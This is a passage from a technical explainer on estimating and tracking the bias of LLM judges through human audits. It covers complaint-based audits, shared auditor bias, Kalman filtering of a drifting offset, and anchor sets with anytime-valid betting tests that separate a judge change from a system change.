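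Sampling by poor uncertainty scores can give worse estimates than sampling uniformly. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports such a case with data on a presidential candidate's approval rating. Its method estimates how good the scores are and moves towards uniform sampling when they are poor. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) updates the sampling probabilities after every label. The probabilities may depend on everything the auditors have found so far, but not on labels not yet collected, and a uniform component keeps them all above zero.

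A developer starting out is safer using a uniform sample or a few strata. They can use the first audits to check whether residuals are larger on answers where the judge is less confident. If they are, the developer can shift later audits towards those answers.

### Auditing only complaints or suspicious cases

Many developers instead check the answers that users complain about. The pass/fail judge in the earlier example passed 3,600 good answers and 1,800 bad ones. Suppose users see only the passing answers and complain about 10% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. Experts check all 216 complaints and find that the judge was wrong in 180 of them, or 83%. Among all the passing answers, it was wrong in only 33%.

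Weighting can't correct this, because the developer doesn't know how likely each answer was to cause a complaint. For the 4,600 failed answers, which no user saw, the chance was zero. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the judge's decision determines which answers can get a label. A random sample of the passing answers would show that the judge had wrongly passed 18% of all answers, but the offset could still be anything from +0.18 (if every failed answer deserved to fail) to −0.28 (if every one deserved to pass).

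Auditing only the answers on which two judges disagree leaves a similar gap, since an answer that both overrate never reaches an expert.

Complaints are still a good way to discover new kinds of error, and the developer can include them in the estimate by treating them as a separate stratum. The experts audit all 216 answers that drew complaints, so each has a selection probability and weight of 1. They also audit a random sample of the other 9,784 answers, weighting each by the inverse of its selection probability.

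### What the positive–unlabelled approach assumes

In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) try to use the labels that selective review produces. They argue that people mostly review fluent or important outputs and skip the weak ones. The developer then has some confirmed good examples, hardly any confirmed bad ones, and a large unlabelled mixture of both. Learning from such data is called positive–unlabelled learning.

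Their method corrects a judge that chooses between two answers. A fixed reward model turns each answer into a vector, and the difference between the two vectors gives a direction from the losing answer to the winning one. The method compares the directions from the judge's verdicts with those from verdicts people have verified, using partial optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of points at the lowest total distance and may leave some unpaired. If one of the judge's verdicts matches the verified ones poorly, the method reverses it.

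The proof replaces random audits with three assumptions about these directions. The verified comparisons must be typical of all comparisons in which the judge agrees with people, those comparisons must all point in roughly the same direction, and the judge's mistakes must point in a clearly different direction. The user must also choose what fraction of the verdicts to match. The proof requires this fraction to be no larger than the share of verdicts that are correct, which is unknown.

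The first assumption fits badly with the problem the method is meant to solve. If people verify mainly fluent winners, a correct verdict for a clumsy but accurate answer may look unusual, and the method may reverse it. The reward model could also share the judge's bias toward long answers, and then the mistakes would not be clearly separate. Zhang, Ding and colleagues report better agreement with human preferences on several benchmarks, so the method may help correct individual verdicts. Even a small random audit is a stronger basis for estimating an offset, because its validity doesn't depend on the geometry of the answers.

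### Biases that the judge and the auditor share

Selecting answers at random does not make their grades unbiased. An audit measures the judge's bias minus the auditor's, so grading more answers will not reveal a bias they share, such as one toward confident prose.

The same thing can happen when the developer uses audits to confirm an improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, analyze claims about AI systems that improve themselves. One judge scores proposed changes during development, and a separate audit then checks the result. They write the two errors as

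judge's error = b + noise

auditor's error = λb + other error

Here b is the judge's systematic bias for a given system, and λ is the fraction of it that the auditor shares. If the auditor's other error averages zero for every system, then

expected audited gain − expected true gain = λ × expected change in b

This follows from subtracting the old system's audited score from the new system's. The difference is the true gain plus λ times the change in b, because the other errors average out.

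Suppose a series of changes raises a chatbot's true quality from 0.60 to 0.62, while the judge's bias towards it rises from 0.10 to 0.20 because the new version sounds more confident. The judge's scores therefore rise by 0.12. An auditor who shares none of the bias finds the true gain of 0.02, and one who shares half of it (λ = 0.5) finds 0.07. If the bias had stayed at 0.10, even an auditor who shared all of it would have measured the gain correctly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng add that if λ is not negative, each accepted change raises the bias b by at least δ, and no change lowers it, then on average the audit overstates the total gain by at least λδ for every accepted change. With λ = 0.5, ten changes that each raise the bias by 0.01 would produce the excess of 0.05 in this example.

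New test questions don't solve this problem if the auditor still shares the judge's bias. Using a judge from another company doesn't guarantee a low λ either, since different models can have the same bias. To estimate λ, the developer needs a third measurement whose errors are unrelated to b, such as a program that checks the answer. This works for arithmetic or code, but essays often have no such check, and a λ measured on arithmetic may not apply to them.

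A statistical guarantee can therefore be no better than its reference. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper, defines its target as the score under a stated reference procedure and makes no claim about true capability beyond that score. It requires the developer to fix the rubric, the blinding and the population to sample from before looking at any confirmatory results. These rules prevent the developer from adjusting the audit to get a favorable result, but they don't remove a bias already in the rubric.

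### Auditors who see the judge's verdict

An auditor who knows the judge's verdict may defer to it. Suppose experts who haven't seen the verdicts would find that the pass/fail judge wrongly passes 18% of answers and wrongly fails 4%. If seeing the verdicts makes them defer in 30% of those cases, they will record only 12.6% wrong passes and 2.8% wrong fails. The measured offset falls from +0.14 to about +0.10 and agreement rises from 78% to about 85%, so the less accurate audit makes the judge look better. In the notation above, the auditor's λ is 0.3.

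The *LongDS-Bench* annotators saw the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, but not the judge's score or reasons. A separate part of the study offers rough evidence that seeing an AI's verdict may make annotators more likely to agree with it. An AI agent had sorted the wrong answers by type of error, and annotators checked its labels. They agreed with the label in 81.5% of 200 cases when they assigned the type themselves without seeing it, and in 89.0% of another 200 when they saw the label and its supporting evidence. The cases were different, so this doesn't prove that the annotators deferred to the label, but the researchers had deliberately included borderline cases in the second set, which should have lowered agreement.

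Other people's opinions can also influence a grader. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judge models rate the same answers with and without a record of what others had said about the question. Seeing the record raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'. The result doesn't show how human experts would react, but a similar effect could bias audits that use a stronger model as the auditor.

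Blinding takes little effort, but it has limits. An expert may recognise a chatbot's style, and a blind expert can still share the judge's preferences. In the *LongDS-Bench* audit, the annotators also used the same reference answers and instructions as the judge. If a reference answer was wrong, the annotators and the judge would have made the same mistake, which the audit would have recorded as agreement.

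### When human graders disagree

Disagreement between experts affects numerical grades and pass/fail labels differently. Suppose the residuals for numerical grades have a variance of 0.09, of which 0.04 comes from random variation in the experts' grading. With 100 audits, the variance of the estimated offset is 0.0009. Having a second expert grade the same 100 answers and averaging the two grades reduces it to 0.0007, while grading 100 new answers instead reduces it to 0.00045. A developer who only wants the offset should therefore have most answers graded once, and a few graded twice to measure the disagreement.

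Random mistakes in pass/fail labels don't average out. If 20% of the answers are good and an expert mislabels 5% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones, the expert will accept 23% of all answers (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05), an offset of +3 points. A majority vote of three such experts would reduce the offset to about +0.4 points, provided their mistakes are independent. Voting won't help if all three misread the rubric in the same way.

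Only one person graded each answer in the *LongDS-Bench* audit, so there is no measure of how often two graders would have disagreed. Grading errors matter here because the offset depends on small counts. If the annotators mislabelled 2% of the answers at random, 4 or 5 of the 9 apparent wrong fails would be human mistakes.

Experts, like judges, can differ in severity, which distorts a comparison if a different expert grades each chatbot. Assigning answers to experts at random prevents this, but it doesn't remove leniency that the whole panel shares.

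Another option is to have a second person resolve disagreements between the AI and the human auditor. Chen, Zhu and Zheng used an AI assistant to record features of 114 studies, and a person coded 30 of them without seeing the assistant's work. The two codings differed in 177 of 900 entries. A second person, who did not know which coding was which, had to cite a passage for each decision and sided with the first person 174 times. The assistant was therefore wrong in at least 19% of the entries, which the researchers could not have learned from agreement figures alone. But nobody rechecked the 723 entries where the two codings agreed, so any mistakes they shared remained.

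### When auditors cannot see everything that matters

An unbiased expert may still lack the information needed to find a fault. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's programs look correct but fail when someone runs them. If the judge and the expert both only read the code, they both pass all of these programs. The residuals on these programs are then zero, and the audit understates the judge's offset by 10 percentage points.

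Auditors therefore need more information about the answer, such as source documents, test results and the agent's working, but they should not see other people's verdicts on it. When Guerra and colleagues had judge models rate answers known to be correct, the models gave high ratings 73.3% of the time without the answer key and 97.5% of the time with it. The extra material must be reliable, however, and a test shows only whether the program works in the cases it covers.

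Where a thorough check is too expensive for every audit, the developer can reserve it for a random subset. The experts grade 100 answers as usual, and 20 of these also get a full investigation, such as running the code or tracing every claim to its source. Then

estimated offset = average (judge − expert) + average (expert − full investigation)

The second average estimates the experts' own offset, and its sampling error adds to the total. If the standard deviation is 0.30 for the residuals and 0.15 for the differences between experts and investigators, and the errors in the two averages are unrelated, the variance is 0.30²/100 + 0.15²/20. The 95% interval widens from ±0.059 to ±0.088. The wider interval reflects the uncertainty better, since the narrower one ignored the experts' bias. It is still valid only if the full investigation is unbiased, and for a matter of taste or a long-term prediction,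 there may be no unbiased investigation available at the time.

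## How can an offset that changes over time be tracked?

An offset measured in January may be out of date by June because the judge has changed or because the answers have, as in the earlier formatting example. *PromptOps* (2026) therefore treats keeping a judge's prompt in line with human judgment as ongoing maintenance instead of a one-time task.

The developer then has to decide how much weight to give old audits. Using only the latest audits gives a noisy estimate, but averaging all of them gives an outdated one. The Kalman filter calculates the appropriate weight for each audit.

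### The filter with one unknown

The filter stores an estimate of the offset and the variance P of that estimate's error. At each step it does the following:

predict: keep the estimate, and replace P with P + w

compare: subtract the estimate from the residual of the new audit

correct: add K times that difference to the estimate, where K = P / (P + r), and replace P with (1 − K) × P

Here w is the variance of the offset's random change in one step, and r is the variance of the noise in one residual. K is the gain, which Gupta and colleagues describe as a measure of how much to prefer the new measurement to the prediction. If nobody audits an answer in a given step, the filter carries the old estimate forward and P grows by w.

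Suppose first that the offset is constant, so w = 0. The developer starts with an estimate of zero and a variance of 0.04, and the residuals have a noise variance of 0.09 (a standard deviation of 0.30, as before). The first audit gives a residual of +0.25. The gain is 0.04/0.13 = 0.31, so the estimate moves to +0.077. The second residual is −0.05. The gain is now 0.24, and the estimate falls to +0.047.

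| Audits so far | Standard deviation of the estimate's error | Gain for the latest audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | – |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

For a constant offset, the filter computes a running average of the residuals, pulled toward zero by the prior. The prior counts as much as 0.09/0.04 = 2.25 audits with a residual of zero, which is why two residuals that average 0.10 gave an estimate of 0.047. By the hundredth audit, neither the prior nor any single new residual changes the estimate much.

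### How often to audit an offset that wanders

Now suppose the offset changes every day, with w = 0.0001, so a typical change is 0.01 in one day and 0.10 over 100 days. The developer audits one answer every m days.

Call the variance just before an audit P. The audit reduces it to Pr/(P + r), and the next m days add mw. After the schedule has run for a while, each cycle ends where it began:

Pr/(P + r) + mw = P

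Multiplying both sides by P + r and cancelling Pr gives

P² − mwP − mwr = 0

and the positive solution is

P = [mw + √((mw)² + 4mwr)] / 2

| Days between audits | Standard deviation just before an audit | Just after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.054 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.120 | 0.112 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.28 |

The uncertainty no longer shrinks towards zero, because old audits become less informative as fast as new ones add information. More frequent audits also help less than they did for a constant offset. When the gaps between audits are short, P is close to √(mwr), so the standard deviation grows with the fourth root of the gap. Halving the standard deviation therefore takes about 16 times as many audits, compared with four times as many for a constant offset.

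One audit every 20 days is far too few for the release rule in the earlier example, which depends on whether quality is above or below 0.65. A standard deviation of 0.12 gives a 95% interval of about ±0.24. The developer can narrow the interval by auditing in batches. With n audits in a batch, r in the formula becomes r/n. The next table gives the number of audits that would keep the interval within ±0.05 until the next batch.

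| Days between batches | Audits per batch | Audits per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 61 | 31 |
| 4 | 221 | 55 |
| 6 | 1,634 | 272 |

With a week between batches, no number of audits would be enough. Even if the developer knew the offset exactly one Monday, it would typically move by 0.026 by the next, which alone gives a 95% interval of ±0.052. The drift rate therefore limits how far apart batches can be, however large they are.

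If audits cost the same whenever they happen, small and frequent batches are best. But each batch usually has a fixed cost too, such as briefing the experts. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, work out the trade-off for an AI agent that conducts job interviews. They track the agent's reliability instead of a judge's offset, but they use the same filter, and their formula for the variance matches the one above. If the noise in a batch average is small compared with the drift between batches, the cheapest gap is

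gap = √(2c / (κw))

where c is the cost of a batch and κ is the daily loss per unit of variance in the estimate. Suppose a batch of 100 audits costs $1,000, and an offset error with a standard deviation of 0.10 costs the developer $500 a day in bad decisions. Then κ is 500/0.01 = 50,000, and the best gap is 20 days. (Their full formula, which includes the noise in the batch, gives 19.) If the drift variance were four times as large, the formula would halve the gap. The hard part is κ, since few developers know what a wrong offset costs them. Zhang and Esposito had neither figure for their firm and did not calculate a best gap for it.

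*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that monitored a judge with about 300 human-labelled explanations a week, giving extra weight to new catalogue items, where it expected the most drift. The judge stayed within the range of human disagreement in every weekly sample during a large online trial. With the noise and drift assumed above, a batch of 300 alone would have a standard error of 0.017, and using the filter to add all the earlier batches would reduce it only to 0.015. A developer who can label that many items per batch hardly needs a filter, except to see how quickly the estimate goes out of date. Because the sample over-represents new items, the team would have to reweight it to estimate an average offset.

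### What happens if the filter assumes a constant offset

Many developers audit a judge once, record its offset and keep adding later audits to the same average. This is the filter with w = 0. If the offset really wanders with w = 0.0001 and the developer audits one answer a day, the errors look like this:

| Daily audits so far | Stated standard deviation, assuming w = 0 | Actual standard deviation of the error | Actual error with the right w |
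|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.057 | 0.065 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| 365 | 0.016 | 0.112 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.054 |

The mistake is harmless for the first month. After a year, the filter's 95% interval is ±0.03, but it should be about ±0.22. By then the gain has fallen to 0.003, which is too small for new audits to correct the estimate, so the actual error keeps growing while the stated uncertainty shrinks toward zero.

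*Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), a review of methods that weather and ocean forecasters use, calls this filter divergence and lists neglected model error among its causes. *On the Effects of Modeling Errors on Distributed Continuous-time Filtering* (2024) proves a general version of this result for networks of filters. If a quantity doesn't decay by itself and the filter's model wrongly omits its random change, the true error variance grows without limit, even though the variance the filter calculates may level off.

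A developer who can only guess w should guess high. Suppose the true value is 0.0001 and the developer again audits one answer a day. Setting w ten times too high or ten times too low raises the standard deviation of the actual error from 0.054 to 0.072. But the filter calculates it as 0.095 with the high guess and 0.031 with the low one, so only the low guess gives false confidence. The high guess also lets the estimate respond faster to a change. However, *Bias-Variance Trade-off in Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observers* (2024) proves that a larger assumed variance makes the estimate converge faster but increases its long-run error.

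### A filter with an offset and a fading drift

An evaluator might have a lasting offset plus temporary errors that fade, whereas the random walk above has no tendency to return to an earlier value. *An Offset-Drift Kalman Filter for Continuous Emotion Recognition and Annotation* (Dong and Zareei, 2026) builds a filter on this model and tests it with sparse human reviews. The evaluator was a neural network rather than a language-model judge, and it predicted a speaker's arousal (from calm to excited) and valence (from negative to positive) moment by moment from speech.

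They define error as the human rating minus the prediction, the reverse of the convention here. If the network predicts 0.70 and people say 0.60, their error is −0.10 and the bias is +0.10. They add their estimate to the prediction, whereas the developer in the examples subtracts the offset, and both get 0.60. With the sign reversed, their model for window k of a recording is

bias(k) = offset + drift(k)

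drift(k) = φ × drift(k−1) + random change

The offset is constant within a recording but differs between recordings. The drift is multiplied by φ, a factor below 1, from each four-second window to the next. A human review measures the sum of the offset and the drift, plus noise. One review can't separate them, but a series of reviews within a recording can, because the drift fades while the offset stays constant (this is the rank condition again). The filter updates its estimates of both at each reviewed window and carries them forward through the unreviewed ones.

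Dong and Zareei fitted the model on 147 recordings from MSP-Conversation, a collection of podcast conversations, and tested it on 168 others. Six to eight people rated each recording continuously by moving a slider. The offset accounted for a little under half of the variance in the errors. The drift faded with a time scale of about 11 seconds for arousal and 21 seconds for valence.

In the test, the filter saw the human ratings for only 5%, 10% or 20% of the windows and corrected each later window as it came. Dong and Zareei compared it with four simpler corrections:

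- carrying the latest review forward
- averaging all the reviews so far
- averaging them with more weight on recent ones
- estimating a constant offset alone, with the same kind of cautious prior as in the first example

The filter had a significantly lower error in all 48 comparisons, four in each of 12 conditions (two emotions, three review budgets and two ways of spacing the reviews). On valence, with 20% of the windows reviewed at equal intervals, it cut the squared error on the unreviewed windows by 70%. The comparisons all use the same test recordings, so they are not independent, but the consistency is still good evidence that the model suits these data.

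When 5% of the windows were reviewed at equal intervals, carrying the latest review forward made the arousal predictions worse, and so did both kinds of average. A recording of average length has only about four reviews at that rate, and these simpler corrections treat the noise in each review as if it were bias.

The simplest part of the model, a correction for the lasting offset alone, achieved 78% to 91% of the full filter's improvement at a 20% review budget and 87% to 96% at a 5% budget. Tracking the drift adds little more because much of it fades between reviews. At 5%, equally spaced reviews are 80 seconds apart, and almost none of the drift detected at one review remains by the next. At 20%, they are 20 seconds apart, and about 15% of the arousal drift and 39% of the valence drift remain. Because the offset lasts, the correction still reduced error in the rest of a recording when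 reviews stopped a quarter of the way through.

Even spacing generally beat random spacing once the filter had corrected the predictions. The advantage was significant at 20% for both emotions and at 10% for valence. At 5% random spacing had slightly lower errors, but Dong and Zareei report no condition in which it was significantly better. Random schedules sometimes leave long gaps, during which uncertainty about the drift grows. Engineers have studied the same problem with sensors whose readings get lost in transmission. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2009) analyses the standard model, in which readings arrive at random times, so the filter's variance keeps fluctuating instead of settling at one value.

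The same people supplied the reviews and the final reference ratings, which weakens the test. If a group of raters was unusually generous, the filter could improve its score by learning that group's generosity. Dong and Zareei checked for this on the development recordings by drawing separate sets of raters for the two roles, at random and with replacement. The improvement shrank but remained significant.

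### What carries over to judges

The filter uses only the evaluator's output and the reviews, so its mathematics is not specific to speech. A developer could treat each chatbot, or each type of question, as a "recording" with its own lasting offset. The results also suggest estimating the offset well first, then adding a drift term only if audits are frequent enough to catch the drift before it fades. If a judge's temporary errors last a day and the developer audits once a month, a drift term will not improve the estimate.

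Even spacing works here too, but audits every Monday would miss any difference between weekday and weekend users. The developer can avoid this by spreading the audits over the week and choosing the audited answers at random from each day's output. This keeps the schedule even and gives every answer a known chance of being audited.

The values of φ and the two variances don't carry over to AI judges. Dong and Zareei fitted them to recordings in which people had rated every window, roughly 11,000 windows if those recordings were of average length. Most developers have no comparable data for a judge. They would need at least one period of dense audits to learn how quickly the judge's errors fade. They would also need several chatbots or types of question to learn how much the lasting offset varies between them, because a single chatbot gives only one example of a lasting offset, however long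 the developer audits it.

For the simpler random walk, a developer can estimate both r and w from batches of audits alone. The offset barely moves within a batch, so the variance of the residuals there gives r. Suppose r is 0.09 and the developer audits 100 answers every 20 days. With noise alone, the difference between two successive batch averages would have a variance of 2 × 0.09/100 = 0.0018. If the observed variance of those differences is 0.0038, drift accounts for the other 0.0020, and w is 0.0020/20 = 0.0001.

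Estimating how fast an offset drifts takes many batches to do precisely. Zhang and Esposito had 14 batches, with 2,611 recorded interviews in all. They estimated that the agent's reliability typically moved by 0.075 standard deviations a week, with a 95% interval from 0.041 to 0.142. The upper end implies 12 times as much drift variance as the lower. They also estimated how long the firm could go without an evaluation before its uncertainty about the agent's reliability was as large as the biggest change they had seen around a software release. Counting only movement that the firm's release log did not explain, they estimated about five weeks, but anything from 1 to 21 weeks fitted the data.

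A change of auditors can also look like drift. In their data, a stricter reviewer scored about half of each batch from May, rating the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the original reviewer did. The raw scores then showed no trend (0.002 standard deviations a month), although reliability was rising by 0.102 a month after adjustment for the reviewers. In an audit of a judge, a stricter expert would lower the labels and raise the residuals, so the filter would wrongly estimate that the judge had become more generous. Zhang and Esposito could correct for the change because both reviewers had scored part of each later batch, but nobody could have corrected for a gradual change in standards that the two reviewers shared.

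### Checking the model against new audits

Every audit also tests the filter, because the new residual can be compared with the predicted offset. The difference between them is called the innovation. If the model is right, innovations average zero, have a variance of P + r, and are uncorrelated with one another, a pattern engineers call white. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) explains that a filter that has extracted all the information in the data leaves only unpredictable noise. A developer can divide each innovation by its predicted standard deviation and check whether the results look like draws from a standard normal distribution. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) uses the same idea for an exact test of audited product changes, assuming that the errors are normal and the model's parameters are known.

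If the estimate from the filter that wrongly assumed a constant offset is 0.11 too low after a year, its innovations will tend to be positive. The average of 50 of them will be about +0.11, with a standard error of 0.042. The developer can't detect the error from a single innovation, because the noise in each is 0.30, or from their typical size, which rises only from 0.30 to 0.32. The developer should therefore look for runs of innovations with the same sign instead of waiting for a large one.

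Auditing more often mainly helps the test detect a break sooner. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* simulates a case where the relation between evaluation scores and real outcomes breaks down partway through. With 40% of released changes audited, the test detected the break in 96% of runs, typically 3.5 periods after it happened.

A failed test shows that something in the model is wrong but doesn't identify it. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics of the Process Noise* (2026) proves that correlated innovations mean correlated changes in the hidden quantity, but only if the measurement noise is white. Audit noise may not be white. If one expert grades harshly all week, that week's innovations will be correlated even if the judge hasn't changed. Nóvoa, Racca and Magri (2023) note in *Inferring unknown unknowns* that, for physical models, long-run statistics of the innovations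 can reveal that a bias exists, but existing filters may find more than one bias that fits the same data. A passed test doesn't rule out a constant bias in the experts' grades, because the filter absorbs it into the estimated offset and the innovations still average zero.

The offset may also jump. When Zhang and Esposito let reliability jump freely at the three software releases and around one unexplained step in late May, their estimate of the remaining drift fell to zero, though with a wide margin of error. A random-walk filter adjusts slowly to a jump. With one audit every 20 days and a gain of 0.14, the estimate would still miss almost half of a sudden change in the offset after five audits, or about 100 days. Quickly detecting an abrupt change in the judge requires a different kind of check, such as the fixed set of human-labelled items in *Who Drifted* (2026).

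## How can a changed judge be told from a changed system?

Suppose the chatbot's average weekly score falls from 0.70 to 0.64. The answers may have become worse, in which case the developer should undo the latest change to the chatbot. Or the judge may have become stricter, in which case they should leave the chatbot alone and measure the judge's offset again. A new version of the judge tends to change the offset too suddenly for the Kalman filter to track.

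A judge can change even when the user asks for a fixed version, because providers may still alter the model, or the software and hardware that run it (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). The five version changes in *LLM Judges as Raters* moved average essay scores by 19 to 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000, three of them downwards and two upwards. The largest change, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, would lower a school's average score by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation, even if its students wrote as well as before. Newer judges aren't always more accurate, either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax models.

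### Rescoring a fixed set of answers

An anchor set can separate the two explanations. It works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, the developer sets aside some answers, say 100, and experts grade them. The answers and labels stay the same from then on.
2. The judge scores all of them. The average gap between score and label is the baseline, say +0.10.
3. At regular intervals, the current judge scores them again, and the developer compares the new gap with the baseline.

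The set never includes new answers from the chatbot, so changes in the chatbot can't move the gap. Apart from random variation between runs, only a change in the judge or its prompt can. If the gap falls from +0.10 to +0.04 in the same week as the average score falls from 0.70 to 0.64, a stricter judge probably explains the whole fall in the score. If the gap stays at +0.10, the judge hasn't changed, and the new answers must have caused the fall.

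Anchors also measure a change in the judge more precisely than fresh audits do. With a standard deviation of 0.30 per residual, comparing two batches of 100 fresh audits gives a standard error of 0.042, so a change of 0.06 could easily be noise. With anchors, the developer can subtract each answer's old score from its new one. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error for 100 anchors is 0.015. The labels cancel out of this subtraction, so the developer can detect a change without them, but needs them to tell whether the new version is closer to the experts than the old one was.

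In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. The developer should save the original scores, because the old judge may not be available later. The provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4, one of the study's judges, before the researchers had finished.

### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

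An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the developer runs it once. A monitor reruns the test after every new score, and each rerun gives noise another chance to cross the threshold. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), five tests on a growing sample produced a false alarm 16.5% of the time. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), 100 tests produced a false alarm 37.6% of the time.

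A stricter threshold can solve this if the developer knows how many tests there will be. But monitoring usually has no planned end, so the developer needs a test that stays valid however often they check the results.

### Evidence that grows like a stake

One such test is the e-process, which measures evidence as the winnings from a series of bets. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that researchers can look at an e-process at any time and stop for any reason without invalidating the result.

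Suppose the developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. After each anchor is rescored, they multiply the stake by

1 + s × (0.10 − new gap)

where 0.10 is the baseline gap and s is the size of the bet. The developer must choose s before seeing the new score and keep it small enough that the multiplier can't be negative. The table uses s = 1.

| Rescored anchor | Gap | Multiplier | Stake |
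|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 2 | +0.20 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| 3 | −0.30 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 1.20 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 2.16 |
| 6 | −0.40 | 1.50 | 3.24 |

If the judge hasn't changed, the gap averages 0.10, so the multiplier averages 1 and the game is fair. Suppose the developer stops as soon as the stake reaches 20. If this happened more than 5% of the time, the average final stake would be above 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, even if the developer checks after every score for years. This is Ville's inequality.

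A stake of 3.24 is weak evidence. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the average gap has fallen by 0.20, the stake typically takes about 20 rescored anchors to reach 20. If the average has fallen by only 0.06, it takes about 150 anchors, even with the best choice of s. To detect a more lenient judge as well, the developer can run a second bet in the opposite direction and raise both thresholds to 40, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%.

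### Two monitors and a verdict

In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li combines an anchor monitor with a main monitor that watches the system's new outputs. In the main monitor, a cheap judge scores every output, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a random 30%. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of scores, and a separate betting test for each topic and scoring criterion checks whether quality has fallen. The anchor monitor uses 200 human-labeled items. For every five new outputs, the strong judge rescores one of these items, picked at random.

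The two alarms lead to one of three verdicts:

- **None**, if neither monitor raises an alarm.
- **Judge**, if the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of outputs afterwards. This number is the guard window.
- **System**, if the main monitor raises an alarm and the guard window passes without one from the anchors.

If both the judge and the system change, the correct verdict under this rule is "judge", because the main monitor relies on a judge that the developer can no longer trust.

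The main monitor uses the strong judge as its reference, not people, so a "system" verdict means that the strong judge's scores for new outputs have fallen. Human experts might not agree that the outputs are worse. Human labels enter only through the anchors, where the monitor checks only for a change in the gap, so an offset that the strong judge had from the start sets off neither alarm.

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a dataset of chatbot answers with human ratings. Each test simulated 60 streams of 1,200 answers, with any change occurring at answer 300. For a version change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on any criterion. The verdict was "judge" in all 60 streams, typically about 500 answers after the change. This is a good result for such a small shift, but a separate comparison puts the detection rate at 97%, apparently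 because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. The main monitor also detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge could not have produced a false "system" verdict.

A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores on new answers too, which could set off the main monitor. Li ran 60 streams in which only the prompt changed and 60 in which the answers also became worse. The correct verdict was "judge" in all 120.

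| Guard window (outputs) | Correct verdicts, chatbot answers | Correct verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The last column shows the results of repeating the experiment on summaries of online posts with the same settings. (The paper's abstract reports 240 correct out of 240, but its results table has only 120 streams.) The stricter prompt lowered scores more on summaries, so that change was easier to detect. The version change was harder to detect on summaries, with 50 of 60 found.

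For comparison, Li applied an ordinary significance test to a rolling window of the same anchor scores, a practice he describes as the industry default. It raised false alarms on 75% of the chatbot streams in which nothing changed, while the betting test did so on 3%. The rolling test reacted sooner to real changes, but 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change.

With a guard window of 50, the judge calls cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything. The window of 300, which gave the 110 correct verdicts, raised this to between 68% and 71%. These figures exclude the experts' time for labelling the anchors. The method was less reliable when only the answers became worse, giving the correct verdict in 41 of 60 streams and usually raising no alarm in the rest. On summaries it was correct in 56 of 60.

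### Why the anchors must react first

A stricter judge lowers its scores on new outputs as well as on the anchors, so both monitors may raise an alarm. If the main monitor does so first and the anchor monitor doesn't follow within the guard window, the verdict will wrongly be "system".

Li also tested a sparser setup, with only 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 outputs. After an artificial fall of 0.25 in the judge's scores, the anchor monitor typically took 420 outputs to react instead of 120. The verdict was wrongly "system" in 48 of the 60 chatbot streams and 58 of the 60 summary streams where only the judge had changed. A more sensitive main monitor also led to more wrong "system" verdicts. With the stricter prompt and anchors rescored at the higher rate, they rose from 3% with the least sensitive main monitor to 33% with the most sensitive.

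The developer can rescore anchors more often or use a longer guard window. A longer window delays every "system" verdict, so a chatbot that really has become worse stays in use longer. Another option, which Li doesn't test, is to rescore the whole anchor set as soon as the main monitor raises an alarm. This would give an answer within minutes and make a long wait unnecessary. At the prices in the paper, 200 calls to the strong judge cost about 31 cents.

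### How well anchors measure the size of the change

A change in the anchor gap shows that the judge has changed, but the change may be larger or smaller on other outputs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) scored machine-learning research proposals with old and new versions of several judges. They compared 48 anchors, half of them chosen as clearly sound or clearly flawed, with a wider pool of proposals.

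| Version change | Shift on the anchors | Shift on the wider pool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |
| Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter |
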